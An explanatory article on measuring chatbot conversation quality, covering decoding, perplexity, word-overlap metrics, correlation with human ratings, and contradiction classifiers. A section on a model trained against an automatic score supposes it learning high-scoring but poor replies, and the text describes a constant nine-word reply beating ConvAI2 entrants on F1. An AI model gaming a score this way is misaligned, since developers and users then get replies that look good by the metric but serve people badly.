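# Measuring whether a conversation is good: perplexity, word overlap, coherence, informativeness and human judgement

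## What an automatic score for conversation would have to do

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, neural networks that learn from a great deal of text to predict the next word. Automatic evaluation of conversation is the attempt to use a formula or program to measure how good a chatbot's replies are, without asking people each time. Researchers borrowed their first scores from language modelling and machine translation, and they have argued ever since over whether those scores track what people value in a conversation.

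"Tracks what people value" can mean several things. A developer might want a score to grade one reply, rank whole chatbots, or guide the training of a new one, and a score can do one of these jobs well and another badly.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

The model starts from the context, which is the conversation so far, usually preceded by instructions from the developer. The program splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The network gives "all" a raw number of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function raises *e* to each of these numbers and divides each result by their total, which gives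 probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The model only produces a list of probabilities. A separate procedure, decoding, picks a word from the list. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so the same context always yields the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling draws words in proportion to their probability, so "all" would come up 44 times in a hundred. The list also contains many odd tokens. Each is unlikely, but together they are drawn often enough to produce weird sentences.

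Most chatbots therefore use something in between. One common method is temperature, a constant that the program divides the raw numbers by before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two alternatives, sampling only from the *k* most likely tokens or only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Whatever the method, the program adds the chosen token to the context, the model computes a new list, and the cycle repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

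Two chatbots that share one model and differ only in decoding can converse quite differently. The two families of score that developers have used most measure different stages of producing a reply. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that people wrote, token by token, so lower is better. It depends only on the model's probabilities, not on decoding. Word-overlap metrics, of which BLEU is the best known, count the words or word sequences that a chatbot's finished reply shares with the reference reply, which a person gave at that point in a recorded conversation.

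Neither formula directly measures the qualities people bring up when a conversation goes wrong. A coherent reply makes sense given everything said before and does not contradict it. A relevant reply addresses what the other speaker just said, or at least the current topic. An informative reply says something specific to this context, whereas "I don't know" would fit almost any context. A good speaker also does not keep repeating the same things.

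### Conversations with a checkable goal, and the rest

Some chatbots can already be scored fairly well. If a chatbot's job is to book flights, one can count how often it books the right one. The textbook chapter *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* calls this the task success rate and also gives a finer measure, the slot error rate. If a user wants an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104 and the system records the time as 11:30, one of the three details is wrong, so the slot error rate is 1/3.

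Newer tests apply the same idea to longer exchanges. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, succeeds only if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. This approach can also handle tasks with many good solutions. *CRAB-Bench* (2026), a test of trip booking, uses small programs to check whether the final bookings meet the traveller's requirements, rather than comparing them with a single correct itinerary. An agent that books a valid flight but tells the customer about a different one still fails.

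Even here, task success leaves out a good deal, since a customer can get the right refund after a maddening conversation. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve voice agents and used code to verify task completion by checking whether the final database exactly matched the expected one. But it needed a language model to judge whether the agent kept the conversation moving and whether its spoken replies were short enough to follow. Each system received one pass rate for accuracy and another for the caller's experience, and no system had both rates above half.

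Open conversation has only this harder part, because there is no database to check after two people have chatted about music. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of what goes wrong when a reference reply is used instead. One friend asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The recorded person answered, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot answers, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are good, but they mean opposite things and share no words, so BLEU gives the chatbot zero. A sentence also has more than one correct translation, but the source text at least fixes what the translation must mean, while the context of a conversation fixes much less about the reply.

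Many real conversations mix small talk with a task. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) studies these, and its evaluation of the chat replies still relies on people or a language model to judge which of two replies is more sensible, more specific or more interesting.

### Why developers want a number anyway

People can rate open conversations, and other measures are judged against their ratings, but collecting those ratings takes time and labour. When Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU, a score for machine translation, in 2002, they pointed out that human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes. The labour also could not be reused, because each new version of a system needs new ratings. They offered BLEU as an "understudy" for human judges when developers need quick or frequent evaluations.

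Chatbot researchers usually save human evaluation for the final check and use automatic scores to guide the many earlier choices of design and settings, according to *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021). The automatic scores therefore determine which versions people evaluate.

Rating outputs by hand takes a lot of time. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, 2026) compares how twenty language models fill gaps in stories under nine kinds of prompt. This is not conversation, but judging it calls for much the same reading and rating. Two raters each scored 300 outputs at about eight minutes per output, or eighty hours of work between them. At that pace, they would need 14,400 hours to score 300 outputs from each of the 180 combinations of model and prompt. The researchers instead had a language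 model do the full job and used the human ratings to check it.

Human ratings can also change from one round to the next. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) describes a translation competition in which the human raters disagreed with most automatic scores about which of two systems was better, but a second round of rating agreed with the scores. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), two separate rounds of rating agreed almost perfectly on a set of chatbots. But that took strict quality control of the raters and a correction for how generously each of them scored, which is too much work for a team to repeat several times a day.

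### Agreement on replies and agreement on averages

To test whether an automatic score can stand in for human judgement, researchers collect replies from several chatbots to a set of contexts, ask people to rate the replies, and compute the score for each one. Then they check whether ratings and scores rise and fall together, usually with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1. Pearson's coefficient is +1 when ratings plotted against scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no straight-line trend, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks, so only the order matters.

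The correlation between human ratings and automatic scores can be computed at two levels. Reply-level correlation compares the rating and score of each individual reply. System-level correlation first averages each chatbot's ratings and scores separately, then compares the averages. The invented figures below show how much the two correlations can differ. Each cell holds a human rating from 1 to 5, then an automatic score from 0 to 10.

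| Chatbot | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / 7 | 1 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 1 | 2.5 / 4 |
| B | 3 / 2 | 5 / 7 | 1 / 7 | 3 / 4 | 3.0 / 5 |
| C | 5 / 4 | 3 / 8 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 8 | 3.5 / 6 |

In the last column, each extra half point of human rating comes with one extra point of score, so the system-level correlation is a perfect 1. To get the reply-level correlation, we multiply each reply's difference from the average rating (3) by its difference from the average score (5), then add up the twelve products. The total is 4, where perfect agreement would have given about 35, so the correlation is 4/35, or 0.11. Within any single chatbot, it is zero. For example, Chatbot B's third reply, which people hated, gets the same score of 7 as its second, which they loved.

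Averaging makes a score more reliable because errors on single replies cancel. Papineni and colleagues relied on this for BLEU, conceding in a footnote that it will often differ from human judgements on individual sentences and need only match them over a whole test set. Their example is a translation that reads "East Asian economy" when every reference translation has "economy of East Asia". BLEU scores the translation too low, but it treats all systems the same way, so the error doesn't affect the comparison between them.

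Wei and Jia point out that the average of a few human ratings is unbiased but noisy, while an automatic score has little noise but may be biased, meaning that its error doesn't shrink as more text is scored. A bias that is the same for every system does no harm, and the score can then be better than a small panel of raters at picking the better of two systems. But if the score favours one kind of system, a bigger test set will not help. Across 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BLEU and the raters picked different winners about 14 per cent of the time, and nearly all of that was due to bias. For ROUGE, a similar score used on summaries, they differed about 30 per cent of the time. In conversation, this kind of bias would probably hurt a chatbot that gives good but unusual replies.

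The gap between the two levels also appears in real data. For translation into English, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports correlations above 0.9 for BLEU across systems and below 0.5 across sentences. The gap can be even wider in conversation. Yeh and colleagues checked RUBER, a learned metric (a model that learns to score replies), on conversations between people with invented personas. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.131 for single replies and 0.997 for chatbot averages. On a related dataset, another learned metric, DynaEval, had a correlation of 0.138 for single replies and −0.996 for chatbot averages, so it ranked the chatbots in almost exactly the reverse of the human order.

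Correlations like 0.997 deserve some suspicion because they rest on very few data points. With three chatbots, a score that ranked them at random would match the human ranking one time in six. With two, the correlation can only be +1 or −1, barring a tie. Yeh and colleagues report that METEOR, a word-overlap metric, has a correlation of −1 on one pair of chatbots and +1 on another, although its reply-level correlation is near 0.1 both times. Wei and Jia add that a single very good or very bad system can inflate a Pearson correlation, and they prefer to count how often a score picks the better of two systems. Human ratings are also noisy, so even a flawless score would have a correlation below 1.

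Which level matters depends on the use. A developer choosing between two finished chatbots needs the average scores to be accurate. But *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* describes chatbots that generate several candidate replies, rank them with an automatic score and send the user the top one. The score in the invented table would be nearly useless for ranking individual replies.

### When a model learns to raise the score

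Both correlations concern replies that chatbots produced when they were not being rewarded for a high score. Jurafsky and Martin describe a last stage of language model training in which people mark the better of two continuations and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If an automatic score replaced those people, the model would learn to produce whatever scores well. Training with the score in the table would reinforce chatbot B's third reply just as strongly as its second. It could also lead the model to high-scoring replies of a sort that no earlier chatbot gave and no rater saw, so the original correlation doesn't cover them.

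Machine translation faced this problem early. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* describes how developers used BLEU to check small changes and also tuned their systems directly to raise it. The paper concludes that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and gives two counter-examples to the score's agreement with human judgement. Developers put milder pressure on a score when they choose the best-scoring of many versions, as they do every day. The third test is therefore to raise the score on purpose and ask people to rate the new replies from scratch.

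## What perplexity and word overlap measure

Perplexity starts with recorded conversations between people, which the developer has kept out of the model's training. For each reply in the recording, the model takes in the context and assigns a probability to the first token the person actually wrote. It then does the same for the second token, with the person's first token added to the context, and so on to the end. The model's own guesses never enter the context. To get the score, average the natural logarithms of all these probabilities, change the sign and raise *e* to the result. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a proposal for comparing language models, defines it this way, and for a text of *t* tokens it comes to

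PPL = exp( −(1/*t*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₜ] )

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after taking in everything before it.

Suppose a person answers "Why do you like the ocean?" with "Because it calms me", and the model gives "Because" a probability of 0.5, "it" 0.25, "calms" 0.125 and "me" 0.5. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.693, −1.386, −2.079 and −0.693. Their average is −1.213, so the perplexity is *e* to the power 1.213, or about 3.36. It can also be calculated by multiplying the four probabilities, which gives 1/128, and taking the fourth root of 128.

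So the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the minimum. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 8,000. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports a perplexity of 10.2 for Meena, a Google chatbot with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation.

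### The chatbot's own replies play no part

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, so a chatbot can have a good perplexity and still produce nonsense. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on twenty-token replies, and is then altered to ignore the context and produce gibberish half the time. Every human reply becomes half as likely, which multiplies the perplexity by the twentieth root of 2, raising it from 10 to 10.4. If the model produces gibberish 99% of the time, its perplexity rises to 12.6. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) reports that enlarging a Facebook chatbot from 2.7 to 9.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) lowered its perplexity on Reddit conversations from 13.3 to 12.2. That is a bigger change than the one caused by making the model produce gibberish half the time.

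A good model can also have bad perplexity. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that if a perfect model lost the ability to produce just one sentence in the test set, its perplexity would become infinite, although nobody talking to it would notice. They conclude that perplexity measures diversity, meaning how much of what people say the model could also say, but measures quality poorly. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) qualifies the claim about diversity with the example of a model that picks every token with equal probability. Its output is as diverse as possible, but its perplexity is very high.

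Perplexity also doesn't reflect decoding, which users notice a great deal. Roller and colleagues varied only the minimum reply length of a 2.7-billion-parameter model, which leaves its perplexity unchanged. They had each version chat with itself, showed people pairs of these conversations and asked which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. People preferred a minimum of 20 tokens to no minimum by 83 per cent to 17. A minimum of 5 tokens made almost no difference, at 52 to 48.

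Hashimoto and colleagues got a similar result by lowering the sampling temperature. They trained a model on 37.3 million pairs of comments and replies from Reddit, then asked crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence seemed, with human and machine sentences mixed together. Their quality score runs from 0, where these ratings separate the two kinds completely, to 1, where the ratings can't be used to distinguish them. Moving from ordinary random sampling to a temperature of 0.7 raised the quality score from 0.56 to 0.92 but lowered the diversity score from 1.00 to 0.57. The combined score dropped slightly, from 0.56 to 0.49.

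Hashimoto and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers report a model's perplexity as evidence of diversity, then have people rate replies chosen by a much more cautious decoding method. This leads readers to think that one chatbot is both varied and good, but the two results come from different ways of running the model.

Popular decoding methods set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Sooner or later a person in the test set uses one of those tokens, so perplexity recomputed from the altered probabilities is infinite.

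### Every token counts the same

Suppose a person turned down an invitation with "no", and the model had split its probability evenly between "yes" and "no". That adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. The sum grows by the same amount if the person wrote "film" and the model had split its probability evenly between "film" and "movie", although the first uncertainty is about whether the person is coming and the second is only about which synonym they will use.

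Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a reply, so a serious error on one token may raise it only slightly. In a twenty-token reply, a model that gives the word "not" a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9 adds 2.2 to the summed negative log-probability, which raises a perplexity of 10 to about 11.2. When generating its own reply, that model would probably say the opposite of what the person said. Another model that predicted "not" correctly but gave each of the other nineteen tokens an 11 per cent lower probability would have about the same perplexity.

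Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) prove in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that no formula can score only the meaning of a text and ignore its wording while keeping the property that makes perplexity attractive, which is that only the true distribution of human text gets the best expected score. Even if two texts amount to the same answer, a score with that property must distinguish a model that prefers one phrasing from a model that prefers the other. They also measured how much this matters on multiple-choice questions, where the loss (negative log-probability) on the correct answer splits exactly into the loss for giving any of the listed options and the loss for choosing the right one among them. Across 49 released models with different vocabularies, most of the difference in loss came from the first part, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Conversation has no list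 of options, so the same split isn't possible there, but a reply can be phrased in many more ways, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller.

Perplexity measures information in the technical sense of how surprising the exact words are, and this differs between paraphrases. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) make this point about research that compares a model's perplexity on a sentence and on its translation, on the assumption that the two contain the same information because they mean the same thing.

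### When two perplexities can't be compared

Perplexity is an average per token, and different models split text into different tokens. Suppose one model treats "ocean" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/32. Its perplexity on that word is 32. Another model works letter by letter and gives each of the five letters a probability of 1/2. It also gives the whole word a probability of 1/32, so it predicts the word equally well, but its perplexity is 2. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* warns against this comparison between letter-level and word-level models.

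Chatbot papers can also report perplexities that aren't comparable. Roller and colleagues report a perplexity of 25.6 for their smallest model and 13.3 for the next one up, but warn readers not to compare the two because the small model has a vocabulary of 55,000 tokens and the larger one has 8,000. Before training, when each model gives every token roughly equal probability, their perplexities would be about 55,000 and 8,000.

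The usual remedy is to divide by a property of the text itself. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models with different vocabularies using bits per byte, which is the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities divided by the number of bytes. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte, so "ocean" has 5 bytes. Both models give it a total of 5 bits, so they correctly tie at 1 bit per byte.

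Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends on the vocabulary, though many researchers call it independent. They took models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability, and varied only the vocabulary. On English web text, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Developers build vocabularies from common strings of letters, so random picks from one produce ordinary text more often than random picks from a list of letters, and the size of this advantage depends on the vocabulary. They also compared bits per byte with scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and programming for 85 trained versions of one network, each with a different vocabulary. The correlations ran from +0.02 to −0.30, where a good measure would be close to −1. Developers can still use bits per byte to find which model and vocabulary together encode a text most compactly,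 but it is a weak guide to which of two chatbots with different vocabularies is better at anything else.

Some chatbots have no perplexity. A retrieval chatbot picks the reply that best fits the context from a store of replies people have written, so it never assigns probabilities to tokens. Liu and colleagues left perplexity out of their comparison of scores partly for this reason, and partly because researchers don't compute it for each reply. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2018 competition in which chatbots made small talk in the character of an invented person. Eleven of the 23 entrants on its leaderboard have no perplexity figure, and neither does the organisers' own retrieval chatbot.

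The organisers therefore added a test that worked for both kinds of chatbot. The chatbot had to pick the person's actual reply from twenty candidates, of which the other nineteen were random replies from elsewhere in the data. This test also has a weakness. When the organisers added the other speaker's last message to the candidates, most chatbots did worse, and the organisers concluded that the models were probably relying too heavily on words shared with that message.

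### Why the likeliest reply is a bad one

Some developers instead use the probabilities to score the chatbot's own replies, on the theory that a reply must be good if a good language model assigns it a high probability. The Meena paper provides a test case, in which Adiwardana and colleagues asked the chatbot "Why do you like the ocean?" and collected replies using beam search and random sampling with a temperature. Beam search looks for the most probable complete reply by building several partial replies at once, extending each with every possible next token and keeping only the most probable results.

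The most likely reply that beam search found was "Why don't you like the ocean?", which misreads the question, since the person had said nothing about disliking the ocean. The second was "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean.", which contradicts itself. All ten replies on the list begin with "Why don't you like the ocean" or "I don't like the ocean", and otherwise differ only in punctuation, a smiley, "it" in place of "the ocean", or a short extra sentence such as "It's beautiful."

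Here are some of the sampled replies, every one of which got a lower score than all ten from beam search:

- "The sea sounds cool and it's really satisfying to swim in."
- "It's beautiful, maybe? I just wish I lived closer to it!"
- "The ocean is pretty cool, I suppose. I like the various types of fish."

A longer one describes moving to Hawaii to study marine biology. The sampled replies have flaws (the top one praises the beach because "it doesn't have anything in it"), but they answer the question and have some content.

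Only the order of the printed scores is worth using. The paper describes them as average log probabilities per token, but the sampled replies score about −13 or lower, which would give a typical token a probability of about two in a million or less. That can't be right for a model with a perplexity of 10.

People like the ocean for thousands of reasons, and the model has to divide its probability among all of them, so each one gets a low probability. A reply that repeats the question gets a higher probability, because after "I don't like the", the word "ocean" is almost certain. "I don't know" fits so many contexts that the model gives it a fairly high probability in each.

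Meena samples twenty replies at a temperature of 0.88 and sends the user the most probable one. Probability is therefore useful for choosing among replies that random sampling has already made varied, though searching for the most probable reply of all works badly. Adiwardana and colleagues say that the method depends on a model with low perplexity, because sampling from a poor model at a high temperature produces odd words too often. This is one way perplexity could matter to users without measuring replies directly, and the Meena team found that their versions with lower perplexity got better ratings.

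Roller and colleagues disagree with them about beam search, having found that it can produce strong replies if the developer controls the length. This fits the 83-to-17 result above, because a minimum of twenty tokens rules out a reply as short as "Why don't you like the ocean?"

Researchers also compute the perplexity of a chatbot's output using a language model that had no part in writing the replies. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) tested this method on sentences of known high quality, treating them as though a machine had generated them, and found it unreliable for judging text quality. A more modest proposal, which *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) traces to Holtzman and colleagues, is that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text. The ocean replies from beam search fail that standard because they are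 too predictable.

### Four ways to count shared words

Word-overlap metrics compare the finished reply with a reference reply. The four common ones differ in what they count. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) gives an example that works for all four. The reference is "the president then spoke to the audience" (seven words), and the text to score is "the president spoke to the audience" (six words).

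**F1** ignores word order. Precision is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, here 6 out of 6. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the reply, here 6 out of 7. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.92.

**BLEU** counts runs of one, two, three and four words, known as n-grams. For each length, it takes the fraction of the reply's runs that also occur in the reference. A run counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so repeating a matching word beyond that doesn't raise the score. All 6 single words match, as do 4 of the 5 pairs (all but "president spoke"), 2 of the 4 triples and 1 of the 3 runs of four. BLEU multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.60. Because these fractions don't measure recall, a very short reply could score well by including only words likely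 to match. Papineni and colleagues therefore added a brevity penalty, which multiplies the score by exp(1 − *r*/*c*) when the reply's length, *c* words, is less than the reference's, *r* words. Here the penalty is 0.85, and the final score is 0.51. This is the standard formula. The version Liu and colleagues print divides by the number of runs in the reference instead, which would make it a measure of recall.

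**ROUGE-L** finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It computes precision and recall from the length of that sequence and combines them as F1 does. All six words are in order here, so the result is 0.92 again. Lin's *ROUGE* gives an example in which word order changes the score. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, which is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

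**METEOR** matches words more loosely, pairing identical words first, then words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), then synonyms from a dictionary. It weights recall nine times as heavily as precision and lowers the score by up to half when the matched words are scattered in separate pieces. In the example the matches form two pieces, "the president" and "spoke to the audience", so the penalty is tiny and the score is 0.85. Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR to fix faults in BLEU. For example, BLEU multiplies its fractions, so a sentence with no matching run of four words scores zero, however well it matches otherwise.

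BLEU is zero when no run of four words in a reply matches the reference. This hardly affects scores over a whole test set, where some runs of four always match, but it is a serious problem for single replies in conversation. Of the replies that Liu and colleagues scored, only four had a BLEU score above one billionth. Most software now adds a small constant to avoid the zeros, and the scores then depend mainly on the shorter runs.

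### Many good replies, one answer key

In Liu and colleagues' film example, the reference reply was "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The table gives all four scores, calculated ignoring capitals and punctuation, for the chatbot's reply and two invented ones.

| Reply | F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
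| "No, movies bore me. How about bowling?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active." | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

A comparison of words can't be expected to reward the first reply, which means the opposite of the reference. The second reply is a more serious problem for the metrics. Like the reference, it turns the film down and proposes something active, but the two share no words, and METEOR's synonyms don't help. The third reply differs from the reference by only one word, but it makes no sense, because the speaker refuses a film on the grounds that they love films.

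One context allows many good replies, but the recording contains only one of them. This is called the one-to-many problem. A word-overlap metric therefore measures how close the chatbot came to what one person happened to say, and if the chatbot chose another reasonable thing to say, its score depends on accidental matches. Conversation is most like translation when the chatbot has already decided what to tell the user, such as the time and place of a booking, and only has to put it into a sentence. Liu and colleagues think BLEU would probably agree better with human judgement in that case, but they add that this still has to be checked.

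None of the four formulas uses the context, either. In another of their examples, a Twitter user writes that they have never felt so sad, then asks whether the other person really wants to hear the long story. In the recorded reply, the other person says they have all day. The chatbot replied "i know, i 'm just so happy for you!!!!!!!" The simplest form of BLEU, which counts only single words, gave this a much higher score than people did, because both replies contain "i". The opposite happened when the recorded person thanked someone for information about a stadium's capacity and the chatbot wrote "makes sense. thanks!" People scored that reply much higher than the metrics did.

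Length distorts the scores too. Liu and colleagues split a hundred Twitter replies by how much their length differed from the reference's. Replies within about six words of the reference's length averaged 0.17 on single-word BLEU, and the rest averaged 0.10. Human ratings of the two groups averaged 2.66 and 2.57 out of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The obvious fix is to collect more reference replies. ROUGE and METEOR compare the chatbot's reply with each reference and keep the best score. BLEU pools the references, so a run of words counts if it occurs in any of them. More references help with paraphrases and with the few replies most people would give. If "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is added as a second reference, a reply that accepts the invitation is no longer counted as wrong.

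But the bowling reply still gets a BLEU score of zero, since the only word it shares with either reference is "about". Pooling references can also raise the score of an incoherent reply that combines pieces of two coherent ones. The reply "Oh sure! I hate that stuff." scores 0.31 against the original reference alone. Adding the second reference, which says the opposite of the first, raises the score to 0.37 because "Oh sure" now counts as a match too.

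Liu and colleagues describe one team that automatically retrieved fifteen extra reference replies per context from elsewhere in its data. This takes little human effort, but some of the references may be bad replies. Another team had people rate the references and built the ratings into the score. This modified BLEU agreed weakly to moderately with human judgement, while ordinary BLEU with the same references did not agree strongly. Most teams can't afford the ratings, however. Liu and colleagues think conversation has too many good replies for adding references to work, since a metric that needs shared words would need an enormous number of references before a reasonable reply was likely to match one.

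### The constant reply that won on F1

During ConvAI2, the organisers noticed that a chatbot could beat every entrant on F1 by giving the same reply to everything. They built the reply, "i am you to do and your is like", from several frequent words in the training conversations. The chatbot scored 19.6 on the hidden test set, where 100 is a perfect match, and the best entrant, Hugging Face, scored 19.5. The gap was wider on the validation set, which competitors could use to check their work, at 20.5 to 19.1.

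If the reply has *c* words, the reference has *r* and they share *s*, then F1 is 2*s* ÷ (*c* + *r*). The constant reply has nine words, so two matches with an eleven-word reference are enough for a score of 0.20. Most English sentences in which people introduce themselves contain a couple of words like "i", "to", "you" and "and".

Adding one word to a reply increases *c* by 1, and increases *s* by 1 only if the word is in the reference. The addition therefore raises the expected F1 if the chance of a match is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.20, any word that occurs in more than about one reference in ten will raise the expected score. "You" is easily common enough, but "snorkelling" isn't, even in a conversation about the ocean, because it only matches if the recorded person mentioned snorkelling too. So a chatbot nearly always lowers its score by saying something specific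 and raises it by stringing together common words, in any order, since F1 ignores word order.

The entrants' chatbots produced real sentences about dogs, jobs and favourite bands, yet a list of nine common words overlapped slightly more with the reference replies. Dinan and colleagues saw this as another reason to reconsider F1 for conversation.

The other scores would have handled this trick better. People rarely write runs of words like "do and your is", so BLEU on four-word runs would have been close to zero, and METEOR would have applied a large penalty for scattered matches. Perplexity would have been infinite, because a chatbot that can only say one thing gives every other human reply a probability of zero.

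## Coherence, relevance, informativeness and non-repetition: definitions, formulas and controlled experiments

Perplexity and word overlap evaluate a chatbot against text that a person wrote. Researchers have also tried to automatically score replies for coherence, relevance, informativeness or repetition without a reference reply.

### Where the criteria come from

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people in a conversation normally cooperate, each contributing what its purpose requires at that stage. He grouped the rules they follow, which he called maxims, into four categories. Quantity means giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Quality means not saying things you believe to be false or have no evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear, brief and orderly. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't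 know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, illustrate violations of all four with replies to the question "What color is grass?" "I don't know" breaks Quantity, "Grass is purple" breaks Quality, "I like pizza" breaks Relation and "is green grass usually" breaks Manner.

Grice's maxims are hard to turn into formulas. He compared Quantity to helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws, you should hand them four, not two or six. A score that always rises with the amount of information in a reply therefore can't measure Quantity. The maxims also clash, because a speaker who knows little can't be as informative as the question requires without making things up. Such conflicts are common, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. Grice also admitted that "Be relevant" hid questions he found exceedingly difficult, such as how people legitimately change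 the subject.

People also break maxims on purpose. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison looks irrelevant, so the listener assumes it hints at something, perhaps that the friend is easily tempted.

Some chatbot researchers have adapted Grice's maxims. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), a survey, restates them as requirements for conversation models. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) adds benevolence and transparency, because Grice had conversations between two humans in mind. In *Not What, But How* (2026), a language model judges each reply yes or no on each category. Other researchers start from the errors chatbots make. The ConvAI2 organisers concluded that their scores did not capture repetition, consistency or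 the balance between asking and answering questions. The Meena team had people judge whether each reply was sensible and specific.

### Coherence as the absence of contradiction

A chatbot that tells a user "i'm a lawyer" and, one question later, "i'm a doctor" has made a coherence error. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) proposed catching such errors with a textual entailment classifier, which decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They count two replies as contradictory if the same person would be unlikely to say both, even if both could be true, as with the lawyer and the doctor.

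Training the classifier requires many labelled pairs of sentences. Welleck and colleagues built theirs from PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers played invented characters. Annotators reduced each sentence describing a character to a short fact such as (i, have_pet, dog). The researchers labelled pairs of sentences with the same fact as entailment. They created contradictions by pairing sentences whose facts conflict, such as liking and disliking cooking, or being short and being tall, and by changing numbers, such as three sisters to four. One classifier labelled 86 per cent of the test pairs correctly after training on this data, compared with 46 per cent after training on an older collection based on image captions.

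A chatbot's own probabilities cannot replace such a classifier. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) gave three chatbots with assigned characters a list of candidate replies, ten of which contradicted the character, and found that the models were highly insensitive to the contradicting words.

The method assumes that every contradiction lies between two sentences. Suppose a chatbot says that its sister has spent her whole life in Peru, then that it stayed at her house last summer, and then that it has never been to South America. These statements conflict only when all three are taken together.

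Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, applied the idea to whole conversations. Crowdworkers continued existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted something earlier, which produced 17,713 examples. The researchers used these to train a classifier *f* that estimates the probability that one message contradicts another. The contradiction score of a chatbot's latest reply, *u*ₙ, is then

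score(*u*ₙ) = the largest value of *f*(*u*ᵢ, *u*ₙ) over all the chatbot's earlier replies *u*ᵢ.

This leaves out what the other speaker said. Suppose a user asks "Do you eat meat?", the chatbot answers "Yes, most days", and it later claims to have been a vegetarian for years. The score may stay low, because "Yes, most days" doesn't contradict the later claim when the question is left out.

Giving the classifier the entire conversation at once helped slightly on the dialogues that crowdworkers had written, where this version was right 97 per cent of the time and the pairwise version 93 per cent. On real chats between people and chatbots, the whole-conversation version dropped to 70 per cent and the pairwise version only to 85. The researchers then deleted from the written dialogues every earlier statement that the last message contradicted, so that no contradiction remained. The pairwise version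 classified about 78 per cent of these edited dialogues correctly. The whole-conversation version managed only about 34 per cent, apparently because it had learned to recognise how people write when they are trying to contradict something.

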